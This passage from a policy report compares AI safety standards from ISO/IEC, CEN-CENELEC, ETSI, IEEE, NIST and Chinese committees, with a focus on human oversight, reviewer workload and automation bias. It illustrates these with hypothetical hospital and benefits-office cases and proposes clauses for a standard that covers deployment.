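Standards have only begun to address settings where several agents interact. The European Code lists collusion and poor coordination between AI systems as possible sources of risk, and agent identification and communication protocols as example safeguards. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which focuses on secure agents that can work together. Those aims are useful, but 50 secure agents with verified identities could still take all the appointments. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe tests of multi-agent settings as underdeveloped, so a standards committee would have few established methods to adopt.

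### The case for limiting capabilities

A developer could reply that it makes more sense to limit what the model can do than to study every setting. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and a safeguard that depends on predicting them may fail when someone uses the model in an unexpected way. A model that can't help someone make a nerve agent can't do so in any setting. The developer also has direct control over the model, but not over how many lawyers a customer employs.

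This is a strong argument for risks where a single failure could kill thousands of people. It is consistent with Guide 51's preference for removing a hazard at the source, and the developer doesn't have to wait for evidence from use. It also explains why the company frameworks give capabilities so much weight.

In practice, though, when a model reaches a capability threshold, the company usually adds safeguards, such as filters or restricted access, without removing the capability. Whether the safeguards work depends on where and how the model is used. For example, a filter on the developer's own service doesn't restrict someone who has downloaded the model and runs it without the filter.

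Measured capability also depends on context. A model may fail a hacking task when it can only write text but succeed when it has a code editor, more computing time and 50 attempts. Google and some other developers try to account for this by testing models with such tools. But to choose the tools, they have to predict how people will use the model, which capability limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

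Some harmful uses of a model require only ordinary abilities. At the June 2024 workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gave the example of phishing emails, which are difficult to guard against without considering how people respond to them. An email asking an employee to check an attached invoice is normal if the invoice is real. A developer that removed the model's ability to write such emails would also remove much of what customers pay for.

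Capability limits don't help with mistakes either. The model that misreads 2% of contracts makes those mistakes because it isn't capable enough, so it would be below any threshold for dangerous ability. A better model might misread only 0.5%, but if the lawyers then stopped checking, 25 of the 5,000 summaries would still reach clients with serious mistakes.

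## How do the standards bodies compare?

No standards body covers design, setting and users equally well, so a law firm that wants its lawyers to keep checking AI summaries would have to look beyond the AI committees. The table below compares nine groups of bodies, including two not mentioned earlier in this report. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, wrote the security standard EN 304 223, which is available free as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In China, the cybersecurity committee TC260 issues AI safety guidance, including a general framework (Framework 2.0, September 2025) and an ethics guideline (TC260-005, May 2026).

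Each cell lists a document and its coverage level. "Process" means a required process, and "testable" means a requirement with a testable criterion. A dagger (†) marks a level based on a draft, and a double dagger (‡) marks one based on a summary or another author's account.

| Body | Life-cycle reach | Design practice | Operating context | Human interaction | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
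| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Process: 42001, 5338† | Process, if selected: 42001 | Process: 42001 | Process at most: TS 8200‡ | Advisory: TS 6254‡ |
| ISO's ergonomics committee | Process: 9241-210‡ | Process: 9241-210‡ | Process: 9241-210‡ | Process: 9241-210‡ | Advisory, on presenting information: 9241-112‡ |
| Functional safety committees | Process: IEC 61508‡ | Testable for hardware, process for software: IEC 61508‡ | Process: IEC 61508‡ | Process at most: IEC 61508‡ | Information only: TR 5469‡ |
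| IEEE | Process, mainly early stages: 7000‡ | Process: 7000‡ | Process: 7000‡ | Process at most, on over-reliance: 7003† | Testable: 7001† |
| NIST | Advisory: AI RMF | Advisory: AI RMF | Advisory: AI RMF | Advisory: AI RMF | Advisory: IR 8312‡ |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Process: EN 18286† | Process: EN 18286† | Process: prEN 18228† | Process: EN 18286† | Advisory: EN ISO/IEC 12792‡ |
| ETSI | Process: EN 304 223 | Process, for security: EN 304 223 | Process, for connected systems: EN 304 223 | Mostly advisory: EN 304 223 | Advisory: EN 304 223 |
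| Vehicle and medical device bodies | Process: UL 4600‡ | Process: ISO 21448‡ | Process: ISO 21448‡ | Process: IEC 62366-1‡ | Absent: ISO 21448‡, IEC 62366-1‡ |
| China's national committees | Advisory: Framework 2.0‡ | Advisory: Framework 2.0‡ | Advisory: Framework 2.0‡ | Advisory: TC260-005‡ | Advisory, on transparency: TC260-005‡ |

Only two entries reach the testable level, one for hardware failure rates and one for whether a system has an explanation function. Neither measures how well people work with a system.

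Most of the other rows look alike, but the required processes cover different subjects. In the design column, ISO 9241-210 covers how people use a product, EN 304 223 covers attackers, and IEC 61508 covers equipment faults. A company could follow all three without asking whether a simpler tool would do the job.

### ETSI's security standard

EN 304 223 has 13 principles, from secure design to secure disposal. Scott Cadzow, presenting ETSI's AI work at a workshop during Poland's EU presidency, traced the standard to a UK consultation on a code of practice. He also listed an ETSI specification on explicability and transparency, TS 104 224.

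One requirement goes further than the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. When deciding whether to create an AI system, an organisation "shall" document the problem it wants to solve and the security risks. It doesn't have to compare AI with other solutions.

ETSI also gives duties to "system operators", including hospitals that use someone else's model. A hospital must test the system before deployment, log what the system and its users do, and give users guidance that covers limitations and failure modes. Few AI standards require so much of a deployer. But the standard covers only security, so a hospital could follow it and test whether an intruder can change patients' scores without testing whether nurses respond to those scores.

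Human responsibility has its own principle, with five provisions. Four use "should", including one that recommends making outputs easy for people to assess, for example through explanations. The other uses "shall" and applies only where human oversight is a risk control. It requires the developer or operator to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through oversight. This is sensible, since a company that relies on a reviewer should have to support that reviewer, but a company can avoid the requirement by not listing oversight as a control.

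### China's committees

China divides this work among several committees, much as ISO and IEC do. The AI committee, SAC/SC42, had developed more than 80 national and sector standards by July 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. The industry ministry has set up another AI committee, MIIT/TC01. Zhao and Xu report that the ergonomics committee, SAC/TC 7, is responsible for guidelines on designing interaction between people and intelligent systems. Because there are so many documents, the table may understate what Chinese standards cover.

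Framework 2.0 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Scale matters because the same error rate does more harm when more people depend on the system. The framework arranges its safety guidelines by life-cycle stage. The 2024 version arranged them by stakeholder, which probably made it easier for deployers to find the parts meant for them. Contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that the framework may become a foundation for later policy.

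TC260-005 gives guidance by role. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) lists over-reliance as a concern and human control as a minimum requirement. Under the guidelines, service providers should set up emergency intervention mechanisms, and users should "use apps rationally". Advice to users is much like a warning label, which is the least reliable risk-reduction step in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

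A voluntary national standard from October 2025, GB/T 46347, is more measurable. It scores an organisation's AI risk management in six areas, such as risk assessment and monitoring, and grades it from "initial" to "optimization". SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) expects large Chinese customers to start requesting these assessments, so the standard could soon matter commercially. But the score describes the organisation, so a hospital could probably score highly without counting how many correct alerts its nurses dismiss.

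### Three published comparisons

While the AI Act was still a proposal, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined eight IEEE documents, several of them drafts (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023, *AI Watch*). Two experts independently reviewed each document using the same questionnaire, then agreed on a score of up to 1 for each relevant article of the proposed Act. Other experts compared the most relevant documents with ISO/IEC's work.

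The score approximates breadth multiplied by depth. A document that covers three quarters of an article at three quarters of the ideal depth would score about 0.56. These are the results for the three documents that the reviewers found most relevant, with a dash where they gave no score:

| Document | Risk management | Data | Record-keeping | Transparency | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
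| IEEE 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – |
| IEEE P7001, transparency (draft) | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| IEEE P7003, bias (draft) | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Although P7001 is a transparency standard, it scored lowest on transparency. The Act's article lists what the instructions for use must contain, whereas P7001 mostly concerns explanations of a system's behaviour. P7001's score of 0.38 for human oversight reflects detailed coverage of how users come to understand a system but little on how they control it. A document that covered both superficially could get the same score, so the score is hard to interpret without the reviewers' comments.

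Soler Garrido and colleagues concluded that the proposed Act did not require every high-risk system to be explainable, and that such a requirement might not even be technically feasible. They thought simpler measures, such as documentation, a suitable interface and well-calibrated confidence scores, could also be highly effective. Few explanation methods seemed to them mature enough to standardise. They criticised the draft of TS 6254 for not discussing the methods' known weaknesses, including their effect on automation bias.

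They also warned committees not to neglect other parts of human oversight while standardising explanations. This was a good warning, because the later explainability standards include little about the people who read the explanations. Soler Garrido and colleagues were more hopeful that a trustworthy explanation could be one of the best ways to help an overseer decide when to override a system. The experiments with clinicians and online workers provide little support for this.

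Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, analysed 517 entries in the Alan Turing Institute's AI Standards Hub database by sector, topic, type and issuing body. ISO/IEC, IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union each had more than 50 entries. Some entries are versions of the same standard, so there are fewer than 517 separate standards.

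The count supports Schiff's argument that organisations face a confusing number of overlapping standards, but it shows little about how much those standards require. He gives ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 on robustness and TR 24027 on bias as examples of documents that introduce expectations about performance, though he notes that such documents often have no numerical thresholds. Both are Technical Reports, which contain no requirements, yet a count would give each the same weight as a standard with requirements that a company must meet to comply.

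*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, August 2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act. It sorts their principles, roles, controls and evidence into eight domains, including human oversight. It proposes that organisations keep a single register of controls, with each control linked to every document it serves. Dhiman has not yet tested this in a field study.

Dhiman criticises the "crosswalks" that many organisations use to pair the controls of one document with those of another, arguing that they can mislead because the three documents differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they treat risk. For example, a system may be high-risk under the Act because its purpose is on a list, even if an assessment using NIST's framework shows that little risk remains. Dhiman recommends keeping both results instead of averaging them.

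### Same heading, different requirement

Dhiman's mapping groups provisions by topic, which can hide differences in how binding they are. The row on human oversight pairs Article 14 of the AI Act with NIST's material on human-AI configuration and controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. Article 14 will be binding, organizations can select which Annex A controls to apply, and NIST's material is only advice.

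In one of the paper's examples, software decides which scans a radiologist should look at first. Dhiman treats the oversight requirement as met because the radiologist remains the decision-maker. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment also made the final decision, and wrong suggestions still misled many of them.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) lists human oversight among the subjects that EN 18286 addresses. A buyer who read only this official summary could easily assume that the standard covers Article 14, but the October 2025 draft contains no such claim.

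The same heading can cover different subjects. Zhao and Xu describe Chinese guidelines from July 2020 that make human-AI interaction a key area for standards, with priorities that included eye tracking, gesture recognition and voice input. A mapping by topic would count a gesture-recognition standard under human interaction, even though that standard would not help someone reviewing 300 benefit refusals a day.

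The standards also differ in the purpose of logging. ETSI's logs are mainly for investigating security incidents, IEEE 7001's are for investigating accidents, and JTC 21's draft supports the AI Act's record-keeping duty. To compare such clauses, a reader has to know who must act, for what purpose, and what would count as failing to comply.

### How each body's remit shapes its standards

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, so a hospital that uses it must decide for itself which conditions on the ward matter. GB/T 46347 has the same limitation.

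Engineering process standards apply to individual projects. They can require a team to consult users or compare designs before it builds anything, but they may have less influence once the project ends. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that IEEE 7000 mainly covered concept exploration and development, and would need additions to cover deployment and monitoring.

JTC 21 writes standards to support legal duties, so the AI Act's articles largely determine which documents it produces. Record-keeping, for example, has its own article and a draft standard on logging. A reviewer's caseload has no article, so it can be covered only under another topic, such as human oversight. Scoring standards against the Act creates the same problem, as Soler Garrido and colleagues noted for bias, which affects most of the Act's requirements but has no article of its own.

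Committees that deal with one hazardous product, such as the one behind ISO 21448, only have to describe one kind of setting, so they can be much more specific about it.

Topics that one body leaves out are often another's main subject. IEC 61508 covers equipment faults thoroughly and operators briefly, while IEC 62366-1 concentrates on users' mistakes. IEEE 7001 describes what an explanation should offer but not how to produce it, and TS 6254 describes methods without requiring any of them. The general AI standards set no limit on how many alerts one person should handle, but IEC 62682, on alarm systems in the process industry, recommends treating about six alarms an hour per operator as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage.

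### Which documents refer to each other

These gaps would matter less if each standard required organisations to follow the others. ISO/IEC 42001 has only one normative reference, to the AI vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989, so any ergonomics standard it mentions is optional. EN 304 223 has no normative references and lists ISO/IEC 22989, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST framework only as informative references.

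Other links between the standards are also weak. The draft of EN 18286 mentions prEN 18228 only in a note, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 does not require readers to use IEEE 7000.

Medical device standards show that a stronger link is possible. IEC 62366-1 refers normatively to the risk management standard ISO 14971, so manufacturers must use their analysis of users' mistakes when managing the product's risks. An AI standard could refer to ISO 9241-210 in the same way.

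Standards bodies also adopt each other's texts. China's GB/T 24353 is identical to ISO 31000, and GB/T 46347 draws on that text and on ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe adopted in 2024. In 2023, Soler Garrido and colleagues reported that ISO/IEC was adopting IEEE 7000. SESEC argues that this shared basis lets companies use one risk process for both Chinese assessments and the AI Act. But adopting a standard does not fill its gaps. ISO/IEC 23894, for example, gives only advice about the operating context, and that advice did not become a requirement when Europe adopted the standard.

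### A correct alert on a busy ward

Suppose a hospital uses the infection detector from the earlier example on wards where 2% of patients are infected. For every 1,000 patients, it raises 116 alerts, of which 18 are correct. During a busy shift, a nurse who has checked five false alerts dismisses the sixth, which is correct.

If nurses dismiss 30% of all alerts this way, they act on only about 13 of the 18 correct ones. The provider can still advertise a sensitivity of 90%, but the detector and nurses together find only 63% of the infected patients (0.9 × 0.7).

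The detector has worked as designed, so engineers searching for equipment faults would find none. IEC 61508 would help only if they treated the nurse's response as part of a safety function, because they would then have to consider how often nurses fail to respond.

Rules against over-reliance don't help either, because the nurse relied on the detector too little. Article 14, TC260-005 and the IEEE draft on bias all warn about people accepting a system's output too readily. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to disregard that output, so an auditor who read the log could take the dismissed alert as evidence that human oversight was working.

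IEC 62366-1 is the only published standard in the table that clearly requires anyone to look for cases where users dismiss correct alerts. Manufacturers have to look for use errors, and dismissing a correct alert fits that definition because it leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend.

Even then, the manufacturer largely decides how busy the test is. If it shows nurses ten alerts in a quiet room and eight are correct, the nurses have little reason to dismiss any. The manufacturer could also argue that the nurse used the interface correctly but made a poor clinical judgement, which would put the matter outside its analysis.

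Other documents might lead a supplier to the same problem:

- Under ISO 9241-210, a design team that watched nurses at work would probably notice the dismissed alerts, but the supplier has to choose to follow the standard.
- Under the prEN 18228 draft, a provider might treat dismissed alerts as foreseeable misuse, though it could also dispute that they are misuse.
- The prEN 18229-3 draft has clauses on overload and reaction time, which could become the most relevant requirements of all, depending on their final wording.

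The hospital has fewer obligations. If it wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it has to assess the detector's effects in its own setting, but the standard doesn't mention dismissed alerts. The advice in NIST's framework would be to test the detector in realistic conditions.

Under EN 304 223, the hospital would have to log users' actions, so it might have a record of every dismissal. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs to detect anomalies and check that the model still produces the desired outputs. Nobody has to compare the dismissed alerts with the patients' later diagnoses, although this would be a fairly easy way to find the problem.

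The ETSI standard barely covers the patient whose infection the nurse missed. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that AI systems and the resulting decisions do *not* directly affect. This may be a drafting mistake, but read literally, the definition excludes the patient.

Hospitals are still better covered than most workplaces. If a social worker with 40 open cases dismissed a correct warning about a child at risk, IEC 62366-1 would not apply, and no other published standard in the table would clearly require anyone to look for the mistake.

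## Why are these matters left out, and should standards include them?

People who follow standardisation give four explanations for gaps like the one that would leave the social worker's mistake unnoticed: human performance is hard to put into checkable clauses, product law regulates the provider before the sale, the people who understand the problem are not on the committees, and committees working to deadlines favour paperwork. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so it matters which is right.

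### Clauses that someone can check

In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it would review the harmonised standards for the AI Act using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. One criterion is that tests must be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

Tests with people are harder to reproduce than tests of software, because people differ. Suppose reviewers catch a share *p* = 80% of a benefits tool's wrong refusals on average, with a standard deviation between reviewers of *s* = 15 percentage points. A laboratory tests *n* = 30 reviewers on *m* = 10 planted errors each. The standard error of its result is:

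√( s²/n + (p(1 − p) − s²)/(nm) ) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Two careful laboratories could well report 77% and 83% for the same tool. If the pass mark were 80%, the tool would fail at one and pass at the other. Testing 120 reviewers would halve the standard error but cost about four times as much.

This helps explain why standards set no pass mark for human reviewers, but not why they so rarely require a trial. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lets providers choose their own limits for the software, and JTC 21 could have treated human performance the same way, as the committee behind IEC 62366-1 did for medical devices. JTC 21 also had trouble with precise requirements in general. When the Commission reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, the main problems it found included how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

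### Duties that stop at the sale

A more restrictive item on the checklist is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties. CENELEC's drafting guidance rules out requirements on an economic operator's "competence or resources". A clause limiting a benefits office to 40 refusals per reviewer a day would probably break this rule, however good the evidence for the limit. But a committee could include a clause requiring the provider to measure how reviewers perform at 40 cases a day, because that would concern the product.

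EN 18286 is entirely about how a provider runs its organisation, which Article 17 of the AI Act regulates, so this standard also follows the law. Article 26 gives deployers organisational duties too, including the duty to assign competent people to oversight. But the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, not Article 26, so JTC 21 had no mandate to write a standard for the benefits office.

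There are good reasons to divide the work. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google staff, points out that a developer knows more about how a financial AI system was first trained, while the company using it knows more about its actual inputs and outputs. The paper concludes that the two have to work together. A standard that binds only one of them gives the other no reason to share what it knows.

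This explanation accounts for much of the European gap, but not the gap elsewhere. ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework both address organisations that use AI, and neither had to satisfy the European checklist, yet both are still vague about workload.

### Who sits on the committee

Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, counted civil society as 9% of JTC 21's members. The Commission cites a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

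Both figures could be right. If a committee of 100 had 9 people from civil society, 12 officials, 20 academics and 12 independents, these groups would total 53. Some independents may also be consultants with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics.

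Neither figure shows how many members specialise in human factors. An academic on the committee could study how nurses respond to alarms or how to compress neural networks. The figures therefore don't establish the claim that such specialists are scarce, though it is plausible.

Workers, consumers and small firms do take part in standard-setting. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that all three were represented at the committee's November 2025 plenary, which had about 200 registered participants. Small Business Standards (SBS) leads the working group for the standards on quality management and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

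The trade unions have less money for this work. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year in EU grants for all its standards work, not only AI, compared with €1.37 million for ANEC and €1.65 million for SBS. In *Expert hearing*, a summary published by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an ETUC adviser complained that membership fees create barriers for non-commercial organisations. The Commission responds to such criticism by saying that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

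More seats on the committee might not have produced firmer clauses, since the strongest words on consulting workers in the draft of EN 18286 appear in a non-binding example. The unions may have got the wording they wanted but failed to get it into a binding clause, or they may have been satisfied with an example. The committee's minutes might show which, but they are confidential.

### Deadlines

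The Commission considers slow standard-setting one of the ten worst barriers in the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. At a hearing that the EESC (2026) held in March, the Commission's head of standards policy listed speed first among the aims of reform and wider participation last.

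JTC 21 finished its standard on management procedures first, and its standard on human oversight is still a draft. This order is consistent with deadlines favouring process and documents. But Article 17 of the AI Act requires procedures, so a standard supporting it would mostly consist of them however long the drafting took. ISO/IEC 42001 also consists of process requirements, although it had no AI Act deadline to meet.

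Deadlines have therefore probably affected the order in which the standards appear more than their content. The order still matters to companies preparing for December 2027, because they can already buy EN 18286 and will probably organise their compliance work around it.

If product law is the main obstacle in Europe, adding human factors specialists to JTC 21 would improve the clauses addressed to providers. The Commission would have to change its request, and legislators might have to change the law, before standards could also address the office that sets the caseload.

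### The Ombudsman's request

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the outcome of 25 November 2026, in which Anjinho found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make those bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

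CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with participating organisations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling applies to a standard only once the Commission has cited it, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, because they would exclude companies that provide AI systems.

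Publishing the minutes could show whether anyone had proposed a clause on workload and, if so, why the committee rejected it. That would be much better evidence about the four explanations than a headcount.

### The proposed reform

In October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that it would:

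- set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which it adopts itself
- let companies use interim documents to support conformity before the full standard is ready
- allow other standards organisations to help with urgent or highly specialised work
- strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities
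- require more transparency, and free access to standards developed under EU law

The Commission expects the measures to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

Some of these changes could help. An organisation with expertise in ergonomics could contribute a test method, and a union representative could read the oversight standard without buying it. Interim documents are riskier, because if JTC 21 finished the rules on the stop button first, providers might rely on those for years before the rules on automation bias were ready.

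In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC supports a focused revision but warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), from two small-business groups and a builders' confederation, asks for more seats for small firms. None of the measures above would extend harmonised standards to the deployer's staffing.

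### The case for covering use

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies system safety, an engineering tradition, to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Nancy Leveson, the tradition's best-known author, treats safety as emerging from the interactions between equipment, people and organisations. In a 2025 paper, Dobbe argues that people who treat safety as a property of an AI model confuse safety with reliability.

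Leveson's method of hazard analysis has four steps. Applied to a benefits office, they could look like this:

1. **Name the loss.** Someone entitled to a benefit goes without income.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The tool recommends, the reviewer accepts or overrules, the manager sets the caseload, and appeals show which refusals were wrong.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** These include an action that is missing, harmful, badly timed, or too long or short. Here, the reviewer fails to overrule a wrong refusal.
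4. **Find the causes.** The reviewer has 80 cases a day. The manager doesn't know this is too many, because appeals go to another department.

A better model would reduce wrong refusals but wouldn't change either cause. An analysis limited to the provider's product would stop at the tool's recommendation. However, two teams can draw the control structure differently and find different causes, so an auditor would struggle to judge whether an analysis was complete.

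The other main argument for inclusion concerns the presumption of conformity. When Anjinho opened her inquiry, she noted in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following harmonised standards can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance. If so, what those standards leave out affects the market.

Suppose a trial with reviewers would cost €90,000 and a provider expects to sell 30 licences. The trial adds €3,000 to the cost of each licence. A competitor can skip the trial, still follow the same standards, and charge less. Neither provider gets a legal presumption of conformity for matters the standards omit, but a buyer comparing their declarations may see no difference.

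### The case for leaving them out

One objection is that value judgements belong to legislators. ANEC wants standardisation to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, and Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the Commission handing public policy on AI to a private body. How many wrong refusals a society should tolerate is a political question.

But when the standard leaves the matter out, the provider decides instead of parliament, usually in private. Anjinho pointed out in her opening letter that committees already face "broader discretionary choices" about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. A committee can require providers to measure and publish the share of errors that reviewers catch, and legislators or the Commission could then decide what share is enough. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2009 that no single kind of private organisation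 has all the abilities needed to set standards on social matters, and that companies in particular lack independence and expertise in values.

A second objection is that **general clauses on context become box-ticking**. Terren already criticises the AI Act's duties for deployers as procedural. Kenneth Bamberger's *Regulation as Delegation* (2006) describes how companies fit new duties into existing routines, which can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. Providers would probably answer a clause such as "the provider shall consider the context of use" with a stock paragraph that consultants copy from one file to the next.

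This argument is good against vague clauses but weak against specific ones. Allison-Hope and colleagues suggest that law is better for setting general direction, while voluntary standards suit particular problems because committees can update them more easily. Automation bias and excessive caseloads are particular problems, so by that criterion they are good subjects for a standard.

Some would reply that **existing ergonomics and sector standards suffice**. NIST expects sectors to fill in the details, and the ISO 9241 principles already apply to all interactive systems. EU law goes further. The 1990 directive on work with display screens obliges employers to apply software ergonomics principles, and its annex requires systems to present information at a pace that suits their users.

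That directive binds the benefits office, which weakens Vatn and Myklebust's claim of a gap, but its purpose is to protect workers' health. If the reviewers showed no stress or eye problems, an inspector would have no reason under the directive to count the wrong refusals they had approved.

The last objection is the **cost to small firms**, and it follows from Terren's comparison of a multinational with a small HR platform. If a trial costs every provider €60,000, a vendor with 3,000 customers spends €20 per customer, while one with 30 customers spends €2,000 per customer.

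The difference is real, but omitting the trial moves some of the cost to buyers, many of which are also small. If the small vendor's 30 customers each ran their own trial for €5,000, they would spend €150,000 in total. With a central trial, they would still need some local checks, but fewer. Providers could also share a set of test cases. Since SBS leads the working group on risk management, small firms are well placed to press for tests they can afford.

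### A gap or a division of labour?

No committee can cover everything, so a standard can reasonably leave a matter out if another document requires it, someone has to apply that document, and the document deals with the same harm. If any of these conditions fails, the omission can do harm. The display screen directive shows why the other document must deal with the same harm.

| Situation | Other document | Who must apply it | Result |
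|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse dismisses correct infection alerts | EU medical device law on use errors, supported by IEC 62366-1 | The manufacturer | Mostly a division of labour |
| An operator watches an AI-controlled machine for hours | EU machinery law, which tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring that takes long concentration | The manufacturer | Mostly a division of labour |
| A reviewer approves wrong benefit refusals | ISO 9241-210, for the design of the software | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Harmful omission |
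| The office doubles the reviewer's caseload | The display screen directive, for the reviewer's health | The employer | Harmful omission for claimants |

The same AI standard can therefore be adequate for a hospital device but inadequate for a benefits tool. A benefits office could change the third result by requiring ISO 9241-210 in its contract, but that would protect only its own claimants.

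## What would a standard that covers them have to specify?

Protecting claimants everywhere would take a standard that both providers and deployers follow. The eight clauses in the table are a proposal for such a standard and do not come from any published document. JTC 21 has no mandate for the deployer clauses, so they would need to go elsewhere, such as in an international standard or the law.

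| Clause | Requirement | Evidence | Responsible | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reason for using AI | Compare the system with at least one simpler option | Results for every option on the same measure of harm | Provider for the product, deployer for the purchase | AI does better by a margin fixed in advance |
| 2. Operating context | State the limits of safe use and a fallback outside them | Test data at each limit | Provider sets the limits, deployer keeps to them | The deployer's records show normal conditions within the limits |
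| 3. Task analysis | List each step, who does it and how long it takes | Observation of real work | Provider, with the deployer's staff | The steps fit into 80% of the working hour |
| 4. Tests with users | Plant wrong outputs among realistic cases at the highest permitted workload | A plan written in advance and the results of every trial | Provider | 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 90% |
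| 5. Explanations | Test what readers understand and what they then do | Answers to open questions, decisions on wrong outputs | Provider | Readers can name the explanation's main blind spot and still pass clause 4 |
| 6. Human overseers | Give them authority, time and training | Rotas, override logs, assessment results | Deployer | Workload within the limit in 95% of hours, everyone assessed within a year |
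| 7. Monitoring | Set numerical triggers for re-assessment | Monthly counts | Both | Each trigger would detect a stated decline within a stated time |
| 8. Information | Exchange limits, errors, changes and incidents by fixed deadlines | A data sheet and a contract | Both | Each side acts on a practice notice in time |

### Why use AI, and within what limits?

The hospital triage tool from the first example gives a dangerously low priority to 2 in every 1,000 patients. Nurses catch nine in ten of these errors when the department is quiet, but only four in ten when it is crowded. These figures and the other hospital figures below are hypothetical.

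Under clause 1, the hospital compares its options before buying. Suppose that in the busiest hours, nurses give a dangerously low priority to 1.5 of every 1,000 patients without the tool and 1.2 with it. Adding a second triage nurse instead of the tool would lower the figure to 0.9, and adding both would lower it to 0.2, because the extra nurse makes the crowded hours as manageable as the quiet ones. A hospital that compared only having the tool with not having it would buy the software and miss most of the available improvement.

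This clause is hard to enforce because an organisation can choose to compare the AI with a weak alternative. An auditor could at least insist on an alternative that similar organisations already use.

Clause 2 adapts the operational design domain from vehicle safety. For this tool, the provider could set these limits:

- adult patients only
- between 5% and 15% of arrivals urgently ill, since this affects how many of the tool's alarms are correct
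- vital signs no more than ten minutes old
- no more than ten patients per nurse per hour

If arrivals exceed ten patients an hour per nurse for half an hour, the hospital has to call a second nurse or switch to its printed protocol. The provider must have tested the tool at that rate, because a trial at six patients an hour does not show how it performs at ten.

The limit of ten comes from the task analysis in clause 3. Observers time the nurses and find that each patient takes 120 seconds of questions, 90 for vital signs, 20 to choose a priority and 10 to read the tool's suggestion. The nurse's priority differs from the tool's for one patient in five, and the nurse then spends another 120 seconds checking, which adds an average of 24 seconds per patient. The average total is 264 seconds per patient.

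Ten patients therefore take 44 minutes, and eleven take just over 48, which is 80% of an hour. The remaining 20% is for interruptions. In the crowded department, each nurse sees 15 patients an hour, which would take 66 minutes. Nurses there have to skip something, and the extra check is the easiest step to drop. An auditor can find this problem before any trial by timing the steps.

The task analysis also sets the order of the steps. Nurses choose a priority before they see the tool's suggestion, because in experiments people who decided first relied less on wrong advice.

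### How many errors does a trial need?

The test in Clause 4 shows nurses planted wrong scores to measure how many they catch. Let *q* be the share of errors that nurses miss, and assume that they are equally likely to miss each planted error, independently of the others. The chance that they miss none of *n* errors is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ, as with the failure-free tests of equipment.

The trial has to screen out nurses who miss 10% or more. For 95% confidence, nurses who miss exactly 10% must have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

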